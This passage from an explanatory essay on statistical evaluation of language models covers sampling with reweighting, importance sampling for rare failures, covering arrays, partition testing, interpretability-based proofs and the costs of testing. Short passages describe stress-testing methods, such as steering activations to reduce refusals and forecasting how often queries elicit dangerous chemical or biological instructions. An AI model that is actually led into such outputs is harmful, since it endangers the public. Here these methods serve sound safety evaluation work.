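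After each answer, the method updates its picture of the new model and sets new probabilities for drawing the next question. Early on it favours questions that would reveal most about the model, and later it favours those whose outcome is hard to predict. Every question keeps some chance of selection. Each draw then gives its own estimate of the accuracy:

estimate = average predicted accuracy + (actual result − predicted result)/(N × q)

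The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the probability of drawing that question. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the average prediction is 70%. The method draws a question with a 0.5 predicted probability of a correct answer, at twice the uniform rate, so q is 2/10,000. A correct answer adds 0.5/2, or 25 percentage points, to the 70%, and a wrong one subtracts 25. The final figure is the average over all draws.

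Dividing by q keeps the estimate unbiased even when the predictions are bad. If one question is twice as likely to be drawn as another, each of its draws counts half as much, so on average the corrections add up to the gap between the predictions and the truth. Bad predictions do widen the interval.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 2,200 models, using the results of 2,200 older ones as history. On MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions across many subjects, 1,500 queries gave an interval as narrow as uniform sampling would give with about 7,500. This fivefold reduction was the best case and required a complete history. With only 0.1% of the historical results available, the advantage over simpler methods was small and disappeared at the two largest query budgets. On a benchmark with no history of its own, uniform sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many queries to match the method.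 The method's intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, but they rely on a large-sample approximation, unlike the exact binomial interval.

The method can draw the same question from a fixed benchmark twice. To avoid this apparent waste, Wu and colleagues set the probability of every question already asked to zero and rescaled the others, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. At moderate to large budgets, the intervals missed the true accuracy substantially more than 5% of the time, and the estimates were hardly more accurate. At small budgets, the change made little difference because repeats were already rare.

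The modified version failed because it divided by the wrong probabilities. Once the method excludes some questions, it draws the rest with higher probabilities, but the modified version still divided by the old ones. The corrections then no longer cancel out, and the calculation of the interval's width is wrong too. Wu and colleagues therefore keep sampling with replacement, though they acknowledge that repeats are a drawback. A rival method that uses the same predictions but passes through the questions once gave narrower intervals at larger budgets, and they name repeated questions as one likely cause.

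Evaluators can still run a shuffled list. In a uniform random order, every question has the same chance of being among the first n, so the plain average of the results is unbiased without reweighting. The hypergeometric distribution then gives exact intervals. Evaluators can also sample without replacement using unequal probabilities, if the estimator matches the way they drew the questions. Asgari and colleagues' seven schemes include some of this kind.

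### Failures too rare to observe

The rule of three requires a very large number of runs when failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million runs without a failure. Even that may not be enough for a widely used system. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a deployment with more than a billion users who run AI agents continuously, where a failure with a probability of one in a billion could still happen many times. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of size n nearly always contains no failures when the failure rate is below about 1/n. Such a sample cannot distinguish a rate of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller.

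Importance sampling is a standard way round this. The evaluator draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and then scales each failure down by how much the proposal exaggerated it:

estimated rate = average of F(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

P(x) and F(x) have the same meaning as in the formula for the failure rate in use, and Q(x) is the probability of scenario x under the proposal.

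In the rare pension example, 40 failing prompts make up one request in 10,000. An evaluator who suspects these prompts could draw half of the test sample from them, keeping their relative frequencies. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 200 draws, about 100 fail, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/200, which is the correct 0.01%. The 95% margin of error is about 14% of that figure. Ordinary draws from the log would need about two million requests to match that precision.

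The evaluator in this example knew which inputs to sample more often, but for a language model, finding a good proposal takes most of the effort. Wu and Hilton studied small models with one, two or four layers and tried to estimate how often random text would make a model produce a particular next token, a word or a piece of one. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs. The best estimates came from the two importance sampling methods, which used the model's internal gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely.

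Activation extrapolation, a different approach, came second. It fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It can work without finding any failing inputs, but it relies on assumptions about the extreme end of the distribution, such as that two parts of the internal state are independent.

Work in 2026 has extended these ideas to whole responses from larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) obtains its proposal by altering a model's internal activations so that it refuses harmful requests less often. With 1,000 samples per query, its estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model's output scores with those of a less safety-trained version, and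 report the 30-fold saving for Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They generate many partial responses and repeatedly shift effort to those that seem more likely to end in the failure. These methods estimate how often a model fails on given prompts, so an evaluator who wants the failure rate in use still has to sample the prompts.

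Importance sampling is unbiased, but a single estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose the benefits assistant also fails on a second group of prompts, which makes up one request in 2,000, and the evaluator's proposal draws this group only once in 100,000 tests. The true failure rate is then 0.06%. In 99.8% of cases, 200 draws miss the second group entirely, and the evaluator reports about 0.01% with a narrow interval. In the remaining cases, one failure from that group gets a weight of 0.0005/0.00001, or 50, and the estimate jumps to about 25%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this problem under-coverage. The exact binomial interval avoids it because it is valid wherever the failures are.

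Finding a failure can also be infeasible even when its probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code for which nobody can feasibly find a matching input. The probability that the model produces a chosen code is still simple to estimate by treating the codes as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task of predicting rare tokens with a method that works on internal activations instead of text.

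Evaluators can also extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a small but measurable probability even if its first response was harmless. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the score exceeded by one query in n should rise in a straight line with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

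Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This makes them useful, and much better than the simpler baseline, which was too low 72% of the time. But the rule of three gives an upper bound that would be too low at most 5% of the time, and the forecasts don't meet that standard. The paper gives no uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts and checks them only up to a thousandfold increase in queries. It also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, and notes that adversaries may adapt theirs to the model.

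## The case for using the structure of the space

Random sampling ignores how the inputs are built. The 4,320 benefits prompts are combinations of five menu choices, and the assistant probably handles many of them similarly. An evaluator who knows how the fields combine, or which prompts are equivalent, can choose a small set of tests that gives evidence about the untested prompts too. This requires an assumption linking the tested prompts to the untested ones, and language models often violate it. For a few very small models, researchers have proved facts about every input by analyzing the model's internal workings, though the guarantees are usually weaker than those from running every input.

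### Covering arrays

Suppose again that the assistant fails on all 40 prompts that combine housing support with single parenthood. Any one of these prompts exposes the fault, whatever the other three fields contain. An evaluator can look for all faults triggered by a pair of values with a set of tests that includes every pair of values from any two fields at least once. Such a set is called a covering array of strength two, or a pairwise array. A covering array of strength t includes every combination of values from any t fields. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes covering arrays as the most commonly used test suites in this kind of testing.

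The benefits form has 377 pairs of values, and each prompt contains ten of them. A pairwise array still needs at least 108 tests, because the two largest fields have 12 × 9 = 108 pairs between them and each prompt contains only one of those. For this form, 108 tests are also enough. The evaluator can draw a grid of 12 benefits by 9 household types, write one test for each square, and rotate the values of the other three fields through the grid so that every remaining pair appears.

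If replies are repeatable and the grader is correct, passing all 108 tests proves that no single value or pair of values makes the assistant fail every time it appears. The array always finds the fault with housing support and single parents, whereas 108 distinct prompts chosen at random have a 64% chance of finding it.

Faults that need three or more values can escape. Suppose the assistant fails only for single parents on housing support who are self-employed, which covers eight prompts. The array has just one test for single parents on housing support, with one of the five employment statuses, so it probably misses the fault. An evaluator can guard against this with a stronger array, but the minimum size rises quickly:

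| Combinations covered | Minimum number of tests | Share of the 4,320 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 108 | 2.5% |
| Every combination of three | 540 | 12.5% |
| Every combination of four | 2,160 | 50% |
| Every combination of five | 4,320 | 100% |

Covering arrays reduce the number of prompts much more when there are many fields. Adding the sixth field, with its ten options, multiplies the number of possible prompts by ten but raises the minimum needed to cover every pair of options only from 108 to 120. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. It has 10²⁰ possible settings, yet one tool covers every pair of values in 180 tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values.

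### How many fields does a fault involve?

The case for stopping at a small t comes from records of faults in ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. In a set of 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four conditions to appear. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

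NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but warns that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect. This advice saves little for the benefits form, since four-way coverage already takes half the list. The evidence is also incomplete, because another 233 of the medical recalls lacked enough detail to count the conditions, and a fault that needs seven particular values may go unreported for years because hardly anyone triggers it. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

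There is no obvious reason why most failures in language models should involve only a few factors, as they do in ordinary software. A programmer writes explicit conditions into ordinary code, while a language model computes its reply from the whole prompt at once. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that covering arrays for deep learning systems also assume that most failures involve only a few factors.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found some support for that assumption. They turned school maths problems into templates with names and numbers as fields, giving about 100,000 versions of each. A single field value often accounted for most of a model's failures. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came from versions where the water part of the ratio was 1. In some of these, the model needlessly converted a cup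 into 16 teaspoons. For another small model, gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7.

But a value can account for most failures without causing one every time. Kim and colleagues studied models that fail on roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of versions. Suppose the overall rate is 0.1%, and a value that appears in one version in 20 accounts for 82% of the failures. Then 1.6% of the versions with that value fail, and 20 tests of such versions have about a 72% chance of finding no failure. Kim and colleagues' method therefore learns which field values tend to cause failures, samples those more often and reweights the results to correct for this (importance sampling). In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate.

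In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested covering arrays directly, on models that answer questions about images. They combined five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, with five kinds of change to the question's text, such as typos, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. They ran all 400, so they could check what a smaller set would have found. Their pairwise arrays had 25 tests, the minimum by the same argument as for the benefits form (5 × 5).

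Wan and Wang looked at questions that a model answered correctly with no changes, with only the image changed and with only the text changed. For two Qwen models, the arrays exposed 53% to 57% of the questions that failed on at least one of the 400 combinations. The arrays cover every pair of values, so they would have exposed all of these questions if each had a pair that always caused an error. In the same number of tests, starting with the strongest changes exposed 65% to 68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures exposed about 80%. Arrays that cover larger combinations might do better, and *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, includes four-way combinations as a baseline.

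### Testing part by part

An older method, partition testing, divides the scenario space into parts and takes some tests from each. The benefits form divides into 12 parts, one per benefit, with 360 prompts each. If the prompts in each part either all passed or all failed, 12 tests, one from each part, would give the result for every prompt. If just one benefit always failed, 12 independent draws from the full list would have only a 65% chance of finding it.

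Real parts are rarely so uniform, and partition testing can then do worse than random testing. Suppose an evaluator splits the form's prompts into the 360 with the rare pension and the 3,960 others, and draws 60 tests at random from each part. If 40 prompts fail, all in the larger part, the evaluator has a 46% chance of finding a failure. Drawing 120 tests at random from the whole list gives a 67% chance.

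Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, explain how to rule out this loss. If the number of tests from each part is proportional to its size, the chance of finding at least one failure is never lower than with the same number of random draws from the whole space. Let part i have Nᵢ of the N prompts and a failure fraction pᵢ. The probability that nᵢ independent draws from each of k parts all miss is

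(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − pₖ)^nₖ

With proportional sampling, nᵢ = n × Nᵢ/N, and this product is the weighted geometric mean of the parts' pass fractions, raised to the power n. The chance that random testing misses every failure is the weighted arithmetic mean of those fractions, raised to the same power. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so proportional sampling is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure.

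Proportional allocation is also the only one that guarantees this for every program and every arrangement of failures. The gain is usually modest. If all 40 failing prompts concern one benefit, ten draws from each of the 12 benefits have a 69% chance of finding a failure, compared with 67% for 120 draws from the whole list. The most finely divided version, which draws one test from each of n equal parts, improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average in experiments with deliberately inserted errors.

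Chen and colleagues recommend proportional sampling for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, but they do not claim it is always best. Leung and colleagues explain that testers who can at least rank the parts by how likely they are to fail can do better by testing the riskier parts more heavily.

### When equivalent prompts get different answers

Evaluators can avoid more runs by treating some scenarios as equivalent and running only one from each group. Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing*, give the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe. There are 255,168 possible games, but only 26,830 if games that differ only by a rotation or reflection of the board count as one. They warn that the program may not treat symmetric games alike. It might make a mistake after a move in the upper left corner but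 play correctly after one in the upper right.

For a language model, the natural groups are prompts that mean the same thing, but results from Wan and Wang show that such groups can be misleading. The text changes were swapped letters, keyboard slips, confused characters, stray spaces and odd capitals. Two people checked 300 altered questions and judged that every one kept its meaning. Yet the Qwen models failed on at least one combination of image and text changes for 26% to 29% of the questions where they had passed every test with only one kind of change. In one case, a model still gave the correct answer, "Black", after either a slight blur or a few confused characters, but answered "Brown" when both were applied. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the same inputs, so chance variation between runs explains little of this.

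However, fewer than 0.6% of the combinations failed. An evaluator who assumed that all versions of a question give the same result would be right about more than 99% of the combinations but wrong about more than a quarter of the questions. That assumption might be good enough for estimating a failure rate, but it cannot support a certain verdict.

Changes in the required format can matter far more. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of errors in the text-formatting language Markdown, compares results on the same prompts with and without an instruction to put the output inside a wrapper. Adding the instruction turned 4,509 passes into failures and only four failures into passes. The instruction changes the task rather than just rewording it. But an evaluator who considered the wrapper a minor detail and tested only the plain version would have missed nearly all of these failures.

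Users of the benefits form cannot misspell anything, but this sensitivity to wording is one reason to rerun the tests whenever the agency changes the template.

### Proof instead of enumeration

With access to a model's weights, researchers can sometimes prove how it behaves without assuming that similar prompts get similar answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to output the largest. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

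To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues studied how the models work. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the items in its input, gives a number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. The model then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest dominates the output.

The first shortcut reduces the number of inputs to check. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the model must answer the input 17, 50, 23, 9 correctly if it answers certain simpler inputs correctly. These also have 50 as the largest number and 9 in last place, but contain at most one other number, either 17 or 23. The proof can therefore cover the full space by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst possible order for each set of numbers, and counts an input as wrong whenever the check fails.

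This cubic proof, so called because its cost grows with the cube of the number of possible values, needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, but they guarantee much less:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
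| Quadratic | 2²¹ | about 30% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to use the worst case for everything it does not examine in detail. Suppose two components of the model both depend on the largest number. A proof that takes the worst case for each separately may use a different largest number for each, which is impossible for any real input. Correcting for this raised one guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation. Small approximation errors also weaken the guarantees, because the proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up, even if they mostly cancel out in the real model.

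A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows up to about 790,000 failing inputs, so it cannot show that the model never fails. An average model fails on only about 13,000. The guarantee is also a looser estimate of accuracy than random sampling provides. With 3,000 random inputs, an evaluator could typically show with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99.5%. The advantage of the proof is that its 95.3% figure is certain.

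Proofs can extend the results of a finite set of tests to an infinite space of inputs. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on inputs of every length. A model that is correct on every input up to that length would therefore be correct on longer inputs too, provided that a transformer of this kind could produce the correct answers. The difficulty is that the required length can grow exponentially at fixed precision, and no algorithm can calculate such a limit for transformers in general, as Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*.

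### How far the proofs have scaled

Work since 2024 has extended compact proofs to other small networks, with mixed results. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies them to 100 networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on the researchers' explanation of how the networks work gave a lower bound on accuracy of nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% bound turned out not to fit the explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a type of layer that the transformers in the Gross study lacked.

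Writing a new proof by hand for each model and task has been a major obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features shared across its layers. The method gives meaningful bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but the errors for the whole model are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

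AI may soon take over much of the work of writing proofs. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol derived theorems about attention, and the proof-checking language Lean verified them. These theorems concern what attention can compute in principle, not how accurate a particular trained model is. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves facts about a given model, such as which items keep receiving the most attention when the input changes slightly, but it does not prove that the model's answers are right either.

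The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has an easier goal. It tries to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights, without a guarantee, at least as well as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. The center's *AlgZoo* presents tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list. For one with ten parameters, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they have not yet managed to understand one with 432.

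Researchers have had more success with untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through a network instead of running particular inputs. The method clearly beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the center to improve such methods, says the methods break down as networks get deeper and calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

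## How small a space must be for enumeration to win

For most trained models nobody has a useful proof, so an evaluator has to run tests and decide how many to pay for. Arithmetic settles much of that question if each prompt gives the same result on every run and the grader is always right. Suppose m of the N prompts fail. The probability that n distinct random tests miss all of them, which Leung and colleagues write as a product of fractions, is

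C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible set of n tests, and the numerator counts the sets that contain only passing prompts.

### Ruling out a given number of failures

To rule out m or more failures with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough clean tests to bring this probability down to 5%. With one failing prompt, that means running 95% of the list. With two, both must be among the untested prompts. If 966 of the 4,320 benefits prompts are still untested, the probability of that is

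966/4,320 × 965/4,319 = 4.996%

so 3,354 tests are just enough. A good approximation for any m is

n ≈ (N − (m − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

Rounded up, it gives the exact number of distinct tests in every row of this table:

| Failing prompts to rule out | Distinct tests | Share of the list | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4,104 | 95% | 12,941 |
| 2 or more | 3,354 | 78% | 6,470 |
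| 5 or more | 1,947 | 45% | 2,587 |
| 10 or more | 1,118 | 26% | 1,293 |
| 43 or more (1%) | 290 | 7% | 300 |

Avoiding repeats saves 8,837 tests in the first row but only ten in the last. (For a failure rate of exactly 1%, 299 independent draws are enough.) An evaluator who can run only a few hundred tests can therefore ignore whether any repeat. One who has already run 4,104 distinct tests should run the remaining 216, because doing so raises confidence from 95% to certainty.

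These numbers apply to an assistant that passes every test. Rejecting a faulty one usually takes far fewer tests, because the first failure in a shuffled list comes at position (N + 1)/(m + 1) on average. If 43 benefits prompts fail, the first failure comes at about test 98 on average.

### The break-even rule

By the rule of three, about 3/p clean independent draws show with 95% confidence that the failure fraction is below p. Full enumeration takes N tests whatever p is. It therefore costs no more than independent sampling when

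N ≤ 3/p

The break-even size is about 300 prompts for a limit of 1% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. The benefits form, with 4,320 prompts, breaks even at a limit of about 0.07%. The agency needs 3,000 draws if it would accept any failure fraction below 0.1%, but a limit of 0.05% requires 6,000 draws, so in that case it should run all 4,320 prompts instead.

A space of 3/p prompts with a failure fraction of p contains three failing prompts. So the rule amounts to running every prompt in the space if even three failing prompts would be too many.

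That comparison assumes independent draws, but an evaluator who has a list can shuffle it and run each test once. In a space of 3,000 prompts, if 1,895 distinct tests find no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the space contains fewer than three. Running the other 1,105 tests gives an exact count. A shuffled run never takes more than N tests, so for any space small enough to list, the evaluator's practical decision is when to stop.

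To show that no prompt fails, the evaluator still has to test every prompt on the list or prove that the untested ones pass. The break-even rule applies only to the failure fraction, not to the failure rate in use.

### The finite population correction

Once some prompts have failed, the evaluator may want to estimate the failure fraction. Drawing distinct prompts makes that estimate more precise, because the sample leaves less of the list unknown. The standard error for independent draws shrinks by the factor

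√((N − n)/(N − 1))

which statisticians call the finite population correction. It reduces the standard error by 5% when the evaluator has run a tenth of the list, and by 29% at half. If 5% of the benefits prompts fail, 432 tests give a standard error of 0.99 percentage points instead of 1.05. At 2,160 tests it is 0.33 points instead of 0.47, and at 4,320 it is zero.

The correction also shows how many tests a given precision requires. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, use it to plan how many pairs of records staff should check by hand when looking for duplicates. For an expected rate p and a margin of error w, the sample size is

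n = z²p(1 − p)N / (z²p(1 − p) + w²(N − 1))

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose an evaluator expects about 5% of prompts to fail and wants a margin of one percentage point. A space too large to list requires 1,825 tests. The six-field form, with 43,200 prompts, requires 1,751, and the original form requires 1,284. A form with 200 prompts would require 181, and at that point it makes sense to run them all. Lam and colleagues likewise have staff check every pair in very small groups.

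Lam and colleagues tried their plan on about 478,000 pairs with known answers. Reducing the share checked from 23% to 7% roughly doubled the overall error. According to the formula, the error would also double with simple random samples of those sizes, although their plan sampled different shares from different groups.

The sample-size formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly when failures are very rare. The exact hypergeometric interval avoids this problem for pass/fail results, but it doesn't apply to partial scores, such as a grade between 0 and 1. Statisticians took longer to develop intervals for partial scores that make full use of a finite list, a history Shekhar and Ramdas (2026) trace in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*. Hoeffding's 1963 interval is valid when no prompt is drawn twice, but it ignores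 the size of the list. After all 4,320 prompts, it would still extend 2.1 points either side of the average, although the average is then known exactly. Serfling's 1974 correction reduces this to 0.03 points, and a 2015 version by Bardenet and Maillard reduces it to zero.

For scores that take a limited number of values, Shekhar and Ramdas prove a lower limit on the width of such an interval. They also construct an interval that matches this limit up to a constant factor when the list is large and the required confidence is very high. They consider that interval of limited practical use and offer others for everyday work.

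### Stopping when the answer is clear enough

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only for a number of queries chosen in advance. An evaluator who checks the results as they arrive and stops once the interval is narrow enough loses that guarantee. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, and the evaluator may stop on one of the misses.

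The table of clean tests does not have this problem. Suppose the evaluator plans to stop at the first failure or after 290 clean tests. Checking the results after every test does no harm, because only 290 passes in a row can lead to a favourable verdict, and the probability of that is at most 5% if 43 or more prompts fail.

For estimates that allow some failures, the remedy is a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method for pass/fail results. The evaluator first assigns a weight to every possible number of failing prompts, from 0 to N. The weights sum to one and can all be equal. After each test, the evaluator updates the weights using Bayes' rule. The interval keeps every number whose weight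 is still more than a twentieth of its starting value.

This works because of how one ratio behaves: the starting weight of the true number of failing prompts divided by its current weight. The ratio starts at 1 and may rise or fall with each test, but its expected value after the next test always equals its present value. Ville's inequality then implies that the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the method has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding the true number, however often the evaluator checks the results.

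Inaccurate starting weights make the interval wider, but the guarantee still holds. After the last test, all the weight is on the true number, so the interval shrinks to a single value. In one example, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas draw from an urn with 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, they can conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls are green.

Being able to stop at any time requires more tests. With equal starting weights, the benefits evaluator needs 874 clean tests to rule out 43 or more failing prompts, compared with 290 under the fixed plan. A single failing prompt remains possible until the last test. Starting weights that favour small numbers of failing prompts reduce the 874 tests to 445 for one natural choice, which has an expected failure rate of about 1%.

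Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also measure how much avoiding repeats helps when scores can be partial. The benefit is negligible for samples of up to about √N and substantial when n is a large share of N. For the benefits form, √N is 66, and their formula for 66 draws without repeats gives an interval less than 1% narrower than for independent draws.

Later methods are more precise. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) proves that its sequence is always tighter than the one from 2020, and suggests using it in election audits, where a tighter interval can settle the outcome after fewer ballots. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) also uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the average score, one gambler bets that the true average is higher and another bets that it is lower. If the candidate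 is correct, both bets are fair and neither gambler is likely to win much. The method discards a candidate when either gambler multiplies their initial stake by 40, which gives 95% confidence.

A gambler who knows when the test will end can bet more effectively. For an evaluator who may stop at any time, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas split each initial stake among several accounts, each aimed at a different stopping point. On lists of 1,000 scores, the resulting intervals were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as a standard approximate interval for a sample size fixed in advance, for six of the nine kinds of list they tried. When the evaluator has run only a small share of the list, a method whose intervals are 1.6 times as wide needs about two and a half times as many tests to reach the same precision. The extra width disappears once every test has been run, because the interval is again a single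 value.

*CELEUS* (2026) tries to reduce the number of tests by combining a confidence sequence with predictions from a smaller model, favouring questions on which those predictions are likely to be wrong. On three sets of 68,221 to 127,600 questions, the method produced an interval five percentage points wide after grading only 2.8% to 4.6% of each set. However, it chooses questions using the tested model's answers to the whole set, so the evaluator still has to run the model on every question. The method greatly reduces the work if people grade the answers, but it would not help with the benefits form, where a program does the grading with almost no effort.

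The same work shows how an adaptive method can lose its guarantee. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, regroups the questions as results arrive and calculates its intervals from those same results. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, the final interval missed the true value 16% of the time instead of 5%.

### What the tests cost

Suppose a benefits prompt, including the agency's rules, takes 1,000 tokens and the reply takes 200. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so each call costs 1.6 cents and running the full list of 4,320 prompts costs $69. The same list costs $86 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50 per million, and $17 on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10. Both companies offer half-price batch processing for evaluators who can wait for the results.

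If Fable 5.2 writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total cost rises from $69 to $415. An agency can still easily afford to run every prompt. With short replies, stopping after 290 would save it about $64.

Agent runs, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools, are much more expensive. Their cost varies widely with the task, so this estimate is calculated from token prices rather than measured. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens of new text in one run, rereads 900,000 tokens of earlier text as its history grows, and writes 20,000 tokens. Rereading stored text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, and Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. The run then costs $1.98, made up of $0.18 for rereading, $1.00 for new text and $0.80 for output. Without stored text, it would cost $8.80.

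| Tests | Short prompts at 1.6 cents | Agent runs at $1.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | $5 | $570 |
| 4,320 (five fields) | $69 | $8,600 |
| 43,200 (one more ten-option field) | $690 | $86,000 |
| 432,000 (two more ten-option fields) | $6,900 | $860,000 |

Each extra ten-option field multiplies the number of tests needed for enumeration by ten but hardly changes the number needed for sampling. Ruling out a failure fraction of 1% by sampling takes 290 distinct tests with five fields and 298 with six. An evaluator might reasonably run all 43,200 combinations for short prompts, but doing so for agent runs needs a strong justification, and the agency would have to repeat them all after each change to the template or model.

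Evaluators of agents often run only part of a finite benchmark. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) used 50 of the 500 software tasks in SWE-Bench Verified and 124 of the 1,266 search questions in BrowseComp. They tested ten models in two settings, with three runs of each task. Running all 500 software tasks would take 30,000 runs and cost about $59,000 at $1.98 per run, compared with $5,900 for the 50 they chose. With a sample of 50, the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 13 percentage points for a model that solves about half the tasks, even after the finite population correction.

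Long prompts can make enumeration expensive even when no agent is involved. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) wanted to test how well language models detect money laundering in two sets of simulated transactions. Each transaction needs its own prompt describing the surrounding accounts and payments, and the smaller set has 1,015,669 transactions. The prompts they released for that set average about 18,000 tokens. If the rest are as long, the input alone would cost about $147,000 for one pass with Fable 5.2.

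Nitarach and colleagues kept all 1,251 illicit transactions in that set and sampled 2,502 of the legitimate ones, favouring those that other detection software rated suspicious. This reduces the input cost to about $540. Because the sample includes every illicit transaction, the share of them that a model catches is exact. The number of false alarms is an estimate, with each sampled legitimate transaction weighted by the number it represents.

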